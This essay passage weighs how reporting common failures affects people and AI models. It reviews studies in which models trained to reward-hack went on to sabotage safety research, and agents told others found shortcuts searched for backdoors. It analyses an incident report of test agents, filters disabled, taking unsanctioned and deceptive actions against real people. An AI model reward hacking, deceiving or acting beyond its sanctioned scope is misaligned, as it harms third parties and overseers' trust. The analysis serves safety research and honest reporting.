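Kumar and colleagues trained agents on Tice and colleagues' misalignment documents and put them in the same fishery. Groups with one such agent lasted the year in only 5 of 15 runs, which suggests that these documents can affect behaviour over a long task after all. Unlike the OpenAI models, though, this model had no long reasoning training afterwards. Fine-tuning itself may also have caused part of the damage, since groups made up only of prosocial agents lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs. Models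 trained on stories of blameless misfortune would have been a helpful control, but the researchers couldn't get usable fishery results from them.

Even this study doesn't isolate the effect of saying that something is common, because each antisocial document included both a claim that exploitation is the usual motive and a description of people acting on it. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the described cases the same and vary only a sentence about how common they are. None of these teams did that for AI failures.

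### Telling a model in a prompt what others do

A prompt is closer than training to the message in a human experiment, because the model gets it just before acting. *Invitations to Search* (2026) tested single sentences added to the instructions of AI coding agents, to see which led them to look for backdoors. When told that others had found shortcuts, Claude looked for backdoors in 10% of runs and other models did in 0% to 4%. Claude's rate was 4% with a sentence about top performers exploring, and zero with sentences about a public leaderboard, a promised bonus or a threat of dismissal.

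The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that descriptive norms work on these agents and competitive pressure doesn't. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per sentence. If so, the main result is five runs out of 50, compared with two for the sentence about top performers, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Even the difference between five runs and none would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

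The sentence also tells the agent that shortcuts exist, which is useful to know whether or not others use them. The signs in the Petrified Forest raised the same problem. The paper's own explanation is that the sentence leads the agent to see finding shortcuts as part of the task. It is also unclear whether "others found shortcuts" refers to most engineers or just two.

Other researchers study conformity in models using opinions instead of misconduct. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), a model votes in an imaginary meeting after being told that some colleagues disagree with its initial preference. The researchers vary the social setting, for instance by making votes visible to everyone, to distinguish going along with a group from treating the group's opinion as evidence. A similar design could properly test how models respond to being told that a failure is common,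 using prompts that say most AI systems cheat on a task, that few do, or nothing about how many do.

### Telling a model that a hack is allowed

People who hear that a behaviour is common may also infer that it is permitted. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid directly tested the effect of permission during model training, and their result looks paradoxical.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes an experiment in which researchers taught a pretrained model some tricks for cheating on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so that it appears to pass its tests. They did this with synthetic documents, which made up 1% of the text in that stage. The model then practised on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, in which these tricks earned rewards. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded,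 such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

Adding one line to the model's instructions during training to say that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented much of this wider misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) includes the researchers' hypothesis that the model has learned from pretraining that AIs that cheat also tend to be misaligned in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating makes it more misaligned in those ways too. On this account, if the instructions permit the hack, hacking no longer implies misalignment, and the model has less reason to generalise from it.

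*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports supporting evidence from the same team. When the team used documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the wider misalignment also disappeared. So what a model has learned about cheating AIs seems to affect how it changes when it cheats. This is a narrower version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which descriptions of bad AIs cause harm only after something else has rewarded the model for behaving badly.

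People made a similar inference in the experiment with Hibbles and Glerks, where they judged a creature less harshly for a cruel act that was common in its group. But in inoculation prompting, the model still gets rewards for hacking and has no reason to stop. The permission limits what else it learns, and the benefit appears later, in tests without the permissive line. The line also doesn't state how common hacking is. The experiment therefore doesn't show that permission makes an AI more honest, or that telling a finished model "most AIs cheat, and that's fine" would be harmless.

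### Why this differs from human conformity

Someone who hears that most people stereotype others already has habits, a reputation and a sense of who she is, so she can doubt the claim or decide that it doesn't apply to her. A base model has no settled character when developers train it on text about AI, and that text helps determine which character it will play as an assistant. This can happen without the model wanting to fit in or feeling guilt that a statistic could relieve. Evidence that people excuse a bias because it is common therefore gives little reason to expect the same of models, and results from models are weak evidence about how people excuse themselves.

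The amounts of text aren't comparable either. Participants in the stereotyping experiments read a sentence or two, while the models in these studies were trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. A handful of reports about AI failures would be a tiny share of a real training set. Turner himself doubted that pessimists censoring themselves would make a difference among trillions of other tokens, and said that developers should change how they train models instead of asking people to stop talking.

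Models can also fail to learn a claim's qualifications. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models adopted claims that their training documents had marked as false. A person who reads "It is a myth that all AIs deceive their users" will usually understand the point, though she may misremember it later. A model trained on many such sentences may learn to associate AIs with deception without learning that the claim is false.

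Developers can also correct a model in ways that are impossible with a person. They can choose its training text, give it two million examples of good behaviour afterwards and test copies that differ in only one respect. Whether this is enough for the most capable models is unknown, because the published experiments used small or mid-sized ones and companies rarely disclose what they train on.

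## How to report that a failure is common, in science and in AI

Unlike developers, who can choose the text a model learns from, scientists can't control what the public takes from a finding they announce. The philosopher Peters argues that they still bear some responsibility for the result. He starts with ten public claims he found through a quick Google search, including "90% of people are biased against women" and "US voter turnout is low". Each claim describes something bad, comes directly or indirectly from a scientific source, and is about all or most of a group.

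Claims like these tell people what others commonly do, think or feel, and many people tend to conform to what they hear. The public also trusts scientists more than most other speakers. So when people hear that 90% of people are biased against women, some of them will probably become more biased, which helps make the claim true. Peters calls this a self-fulfilment effect. Scientists have a duty to avoid harm they can reasonably foresee, and he thinks they should foresee this harm because psychologists have been publishing on descriptive norms for about 30 years. He compares them to members of a hiring committee, who he says ought to know about implicit bias even if they have never heard of it.

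He draws two principles from this. The first, communicative risk anticipation, is that scientists should assess whether a public claim is likely to cause harm by making itself true, and consider ways to reduce that risk. They don't have to change anything, because the claim may do more good than harm. For example, the news that Britons were unusually reluctant to wear masks during the pandemic may have put some people off masks, but the government may also have needed to know this before making masks compulsory.

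Under the second principle, the generality constraint, scientists should say how many people a claim covers and in which population, and should not make the claim broader or vaguer than the evidence allows, unless they have an overriding reason. Peters worries most about generics, sentences about a kind of thing that give no quantity, such as "men resist green behavior". "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a true generic, although fewer than 10% of mosquitoes carry it. But he cites research in which people who knew little about a group took a generic to cover nearly all its members. In another study he cites, researchers found generics throughout 1,149 psychology articles, and scientists with small samples used them as often as those with large ones.

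### How strong is the case for careful wording?

Peters admits that nobody had tested whether his ten claims have the effects he fears. He generalises from experiments on other messages. He says his argument has firmer support than earlier warnings based on stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a stereotype about one's own group, because later studies failed to replicate that effect. But several of the experiments he relies on now look weaker too, including the San Marcos electricity study, which lacked a control group, and the stereotyping experiments, whose result did not replicate in Rotterdam.

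Some experiments he mentions in a footnote support giving numbers more directly. Researchers told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of earlier participants had acted in a certain way, and the larger the share, the more people intended to do the same. So if a vague claim makes people imagine 80% when the truth is 20%, giving the true figure should do less harm. But these experiments measured intentions rather than actions, and they don't support giving the figure when it really is 80%.

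Peters also argues that even a tiny effect matters if millions of people hear the claim, and that even a slight chance of serious harm is worth considering. That is right, but it applies to benefits as well. If a headline makes one reader in a thousand slightly more biased and another slightly more careful, a larger audience multiplies both effects without changing which is greater. The argument gives scientists a reason to consider a claim's consequences, but no reason to expect them to be bad.

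Naming a narrower group could even make imitation more likely if its members care more about one another than about people in general. Peters cites evidence that readers think findings stated in generic language apply more widely, but this doesn't show that readers copy the behaviour more.

Accuracy is a better reason for the generality constraint than the risk of imitation, as Peters partly recognises. A psychologist who tested 200 students shouldn't write "people", whether or not anyone will copy the students. Following the constraint takes a few extra words and corrects many exaggerations. But sometimes the evidence does show that most people have a fault. Precise wording can't then remove the risk, as Peters concedes, and the remaining choice is whether to publish the figure at all.

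### The cost of denying a bias

People who never hear the figure keep their earlier belief, which may be that the problem is over. In two studies, evaluators who believed roughly this showed more bias than others.

*Committees with implicit biases promote fewer women* (Régner, Thinus-Blanc and colleagues, 2019) followed 40 committees that choose scientists for elite research posts in France. In the first year, the committees learned just before they met that researchers would examine bias against women. Soon afterwards, 414 members took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they linked science with men, and answered questions about why women were underrepresented in science. A year later, the same committees made another round of decisions without a reminder of the study.

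The researchers divided women's success rate by men's, so a ratio below 1 meant a committee favoured men. On average, the committees favoured neither sex. But in the second year, committees that implicitly linked science more strongly with men promoted relatively fewer women if their members also doubted that outside barriers hold women back. Among these committees, the ratio was an estimated 0.61 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of implicit association. Among committees that believed in such barriers, implicit association made no detectable difference (0.13, interval −0.31 to 0.56).

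Régner and colleagues warn that the study is correlational and too small to detect this pattern reliably. Each committee chose only about 11 people a year, so one or two appointments could greatly change the ratio of women's selection rate to men's. One committee chose 1 of about 9 women and 9 of about 46 men in the first year, a ratio of 0.57. The next year it chose 2 of 7 women and 5 of 42 men, a ratio of 2.40. The researchers measured the outcome in four ways, and when they excluded the first year's decisions, the pattern was statistically significant for only one of the four.

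The questionnaire also measured more than doubt about bias. Its score combined beliefs that women face discrimination and family constraints with beliefs that they have the ability for science and are likely to succeed in it. A committee could therefore score low because its members thought women were less able, and it might then promote fewer women regardless of its views on discrimination. On the discrimination question alone, the first year's results showed the opposite pattern. Committees that blamed discrimination more had just promoted relatively fewer women (*r* = −0.43), though they answered after making their decisions, which may have influenced their answers.

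Begeny, Ryan and colleagues ran a cleaner test in British veterinary medicine, where more than half of vets are women (*In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists*, 2020). They showed 254 people with managerial experience the same performance review of a vet, randomly named Mark or Elizabeth. After evaluating the vet, the managers said whether they thought discrimination against women in the profession was still a problem. About 45% thought it wasn't, and 41% thought it was. The table shows how much better Mark did than Elizabeth, as estimated for managers whose belief was one standard deviation above or below the average.

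| Manager's view | Mark's advantage in competence (1 to 7 scale) | Mark's advantage in advised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination is still a problem | −0.13 (−0.46 to 0.20) | −£303 (−£1,943 to £1,337) |
| Discrimination is no longer a problem | 0.48 (0.15 to 0.80) | £2,564 (£947 to £4,182) |

Managers who thought discrimination was over advised paying Mark about 8% more than a woman with an identical record. Because the names were assigned at random, this difference is hard to explain except as bias. But the managers' beliefs weren't assigned at random. Managers who care about fairness may both notice discrimination and avoid it, in which case persuading the others that it exists wouldn't necessarily make them fairer. Begeny and colleagues suspect that some managers sincerely inferred from the number of female vets that discrimination was over, while others denied discrimination to justify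 sexist attitudes. Evidence of continuing bias could help the first group but probably not the second.

In both studies, evaluators who thought bias was common didn't show more of it, which suggests that conformity wasn't the main influence on them. The researchers only measured what people believed and didn't tell anyone that bias was common, so the results don't show that telling people would have helped, but they do make it harder to assume that saying nothing is safe.

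Staying silent about a common failure can also reduce support for fixing it. *Overestimating women's representation in medicine* cites limited earlier research in which people who overestimated the number of women in a field were less willing to support measures to help women in it. This mistake is easy to make about British medicine, where women are more than half of medical graduates but fewer than 15% of consultants in surgical specialties.

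### Developers, users and future models

The ten claims concern people. People also read reports that many AI systems share a failure, but most of these readers don't have the failure themselves. Developers may be able to fix it, and users have to decide when to trust a system that has it. The reports may also end up in the training data of later models.

A developer who reads that every company's models deceive their testers may treat deception as a normal defect, much as a park visitor might pocket a stone after reading that many others do. If she hears instead that rivals have found a remedy, she may want to catch up. Both predictions are drawn by analogy from experiments on park visitors, students, teachers and citizens, not AI developers. To test them, researchers could give developers the same bug report, tell only some of them that other companies' models have the bug, and record how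 many in each group fix it.

Developers may behave differently from a visitor in a park, because they can check the claim against their own test records and several people usually have a say before a company releases a model. A company may also release a flawed model because it fears losing customers, whatever its staff think is normal. When many systems have the same failure, that suggests a shared cause that no company would find by studying only its own model. Leaving out how common a failure is, to avoid making it seem normal, would deprive developers of that clue.

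#### Do warnings change how people use chatbots?

Telling users how often a chatbot makes mistakes informs them about a tool. They can't conform to its errors as people conform to their neighbours' habits. Telling them that most users never check its answers would be different, because that describes users' own behaviour and might encourage more of it. A warning about a chatbot's errors works if it makes people rely less on wrong answers without making them reject right ones.

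Users often can't detect the errors themselves, so they need some help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

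Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also agreed with the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones (78% against 67%) when it gave no sources or explanation. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so users probably do better on ordinary questions, though people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

Telling users how often a model errs might substitute for the feedback they lack. Jones and colleagues cite experiments on simpler systems in which people relied more on the advice when they were told the system was more accurate. They also say that no previous study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the accuracy people were told about or observed. Their own experiments varied the accuracy people observed, so it remains unclear whether telling someone "this assistant is wrong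 30% of the time" would protect them during a persuasive conversation.

Researchers have tested vaguer warnings and found weak effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. In one, medical students followed a chatbot's diagnostic advice just as readily with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In another, countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the particular false statements they read. If users already know that chatbots make mistakes, the warning doesn't help them decide which answer to check.

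More specific descriptions seem to work better. The review also covers an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who told users what kinds of error a system tended to make. In three tasks, these users became better at detecting errors and at judging when to rely on the system. Blanchard and colleagues call the approach promising but say there is little evidence so far. Most of the studies they reviewed recorded only whether people relied on an answer, so it is often unclear whether a warning failed because people ignored it or because they checked the answer and missed the mistake.

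A warning that merely makes people warier can do harm. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. As an invented example, suppose a shop's chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a customer would get 60 right on her own. If she always follows the chatbot, she is right 90 times. If a vague warning makes her ignore 20 answers at random and use her own judgement instead, she is right 84 times. But if she learns that eight of the ten errors are among the ten answers about refunds, and ignores only those ten answers, she is right 94 times.

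Organisations may also treat a general warning as a substitute for correcting the chatbot, but courts may not accept that. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the misleading information the chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

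#### Reports as training data

No one knows whether a report of this kind affects later models. The training experiments used large sets of synthetic documents about misbehaving AI and didn't test the effect of a few accurate incident reports.

Careful wording may not help much when a model is trained on a report, since the model can miss a qualification that a person would understand. But developers who worry about a report can leave it out of the training data, so its writer doesn't need to withhold information from human readers.

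### One incident in three drafts

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, disclosed a failure of this kind. According to its *Incident Report*, staff set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. They deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to prevent misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, some involving deception. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

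Suppose a press officer is choosing between three ways of reporting this.

| Draft | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline | AI agents routinely break rules. |
| Figures | In 10 of 122 runs (8%), AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse. |
| Figures and response | The same two sentences, followed by: This conduct is unacceptable. We are tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they run and checking that agents can solve each task as intended. |

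#### From the headline to the figures

The headline draft is a generic statement with "routinely" added. Readers can't tell whether agents broke the rules in 8% of cases or 80%, which agents did so, or what the testers had allowed. A developer could conclude that rule-breaking is normal for the industry, while a user could decide to distrust every AI tool or could ignore the headline because it gives her nothing to check.

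Published headlines weren't much more specific. They included Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Both articles named the two models involved, but someone who read only the headlines wouldn't learn that the other five had taken no such actions.

The draft with figures follows Peters's generality constraint by giving a number and the conditions under which the failure occurs. The experiments with stated shares of 20%, 50% and 80% support giving the number, because people who would otherwise imagine a larger one may be less inclined to treat the behaviour as normal. Cabrera and colleagues' experiment supports giving the conditions, because users who know when a system fails can be careful at those times. None of these experiments involved reports of AI agents breaking rules, so their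 support is indirect, but the change is worth making for accuracy alone.

But 8% isn't accurate for every model. AISI reports how many runs used each of the two models involved, and says that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in the same run. Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
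| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The pooled figure is less than half of Mythos 5's rate, and it would have been lower still if the institute had tested more models that behaved well, even with no change in Mythos 5's behavior. The draft should therefore give the rate for each model. That would also make it more like personal feedback for the two companies, since neither could reassure itself with an industry average. The Italian teachers' results give some reason to think such feedback can change decisions, though companies may respond differently.

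The 21% is uncertain. If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't fully independent: one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. None of the five other models was run enough times to establish that its rate is zero. Even their 44 runs combined are compatible with a rate of up to about 8%.

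Some of the conditions could also serve as an excuse. A developer may read "the filters were off" and decide that the result doesn't concern the product she sells. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and an accurate draft should include that so readers don't assume the rate is low. It should also mention that in some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same with correct instructions.

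The report also contains a prevalence message about the testers themselves. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in the evaluation of advanced AI. Other evaluators need to know this because they may face the same risk, but it could also excuse the choice. AISI reduces that danger by adding that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

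#### Adding disapproval and a response

The last draft adds two things, and the evidence for them differs. "This conduct is unacceptable" gives the speaker's own view, so it resembles an instruction. Instructions worked well on park signs but had no clear effect on the French students. The sentence would report a moral norm if it truthfully said that most developers and evaluators condemn such actions. Even that might not be enough when readers also learn that the conduct is common, as the healthy-eating study suggested.

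The list of measures is closer to the effort message, which did better than a bare prevalence message in experiments by a single team. The two differ, though, because "most people try to overcome their stereotypes" describes a majority, while AISI can speak only for itself. The measures include tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and a search of past evaluations for similar behaviour. They are useful even if they don't change any norm, because another laboratory can adopt them and outsiders can later ask whether AISI carried them out.

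Users who read that experts are dealing with the problem may stop worrying about it, although better monitoring at a testing institute doesn't make any product safer. The draft should therefore say what remains unsolved. A sentence about tighter controls also gives future models little to imitate, because it describes good behavior by people, not by an AI. The writer could add that the agents took no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs. That is true and useful to human readers too, provided it appears alongside the 21% and doesn't replace it.

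#### No draft may understate the rate

Concern about norms never justifies reporting a failure as rarer than it is. A writer could do that here without stating a false number, by presenting the pooled 8% as the rate for Mythos 5 or by dividing the 19 actions by the thousands of harmless steps that agents probably took. If agents had broken the rules in 112 runs instead of 10, the writer would have to report 92%, even if Peters were right about every self-fulfilling effect he fears. His principle that claims should not be broader than the evidence is no reason to understate what the evidence shows.

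The reason is practical as well as ethical. Readers use the rate to decide how tightly to restrict an agent and how closely to watch it. In the most serious case, a person stopped the agent by noticing something wrong and refusing to cooperate, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. If such people believe the behaviour is rarer than it is, they may be less careful next time.
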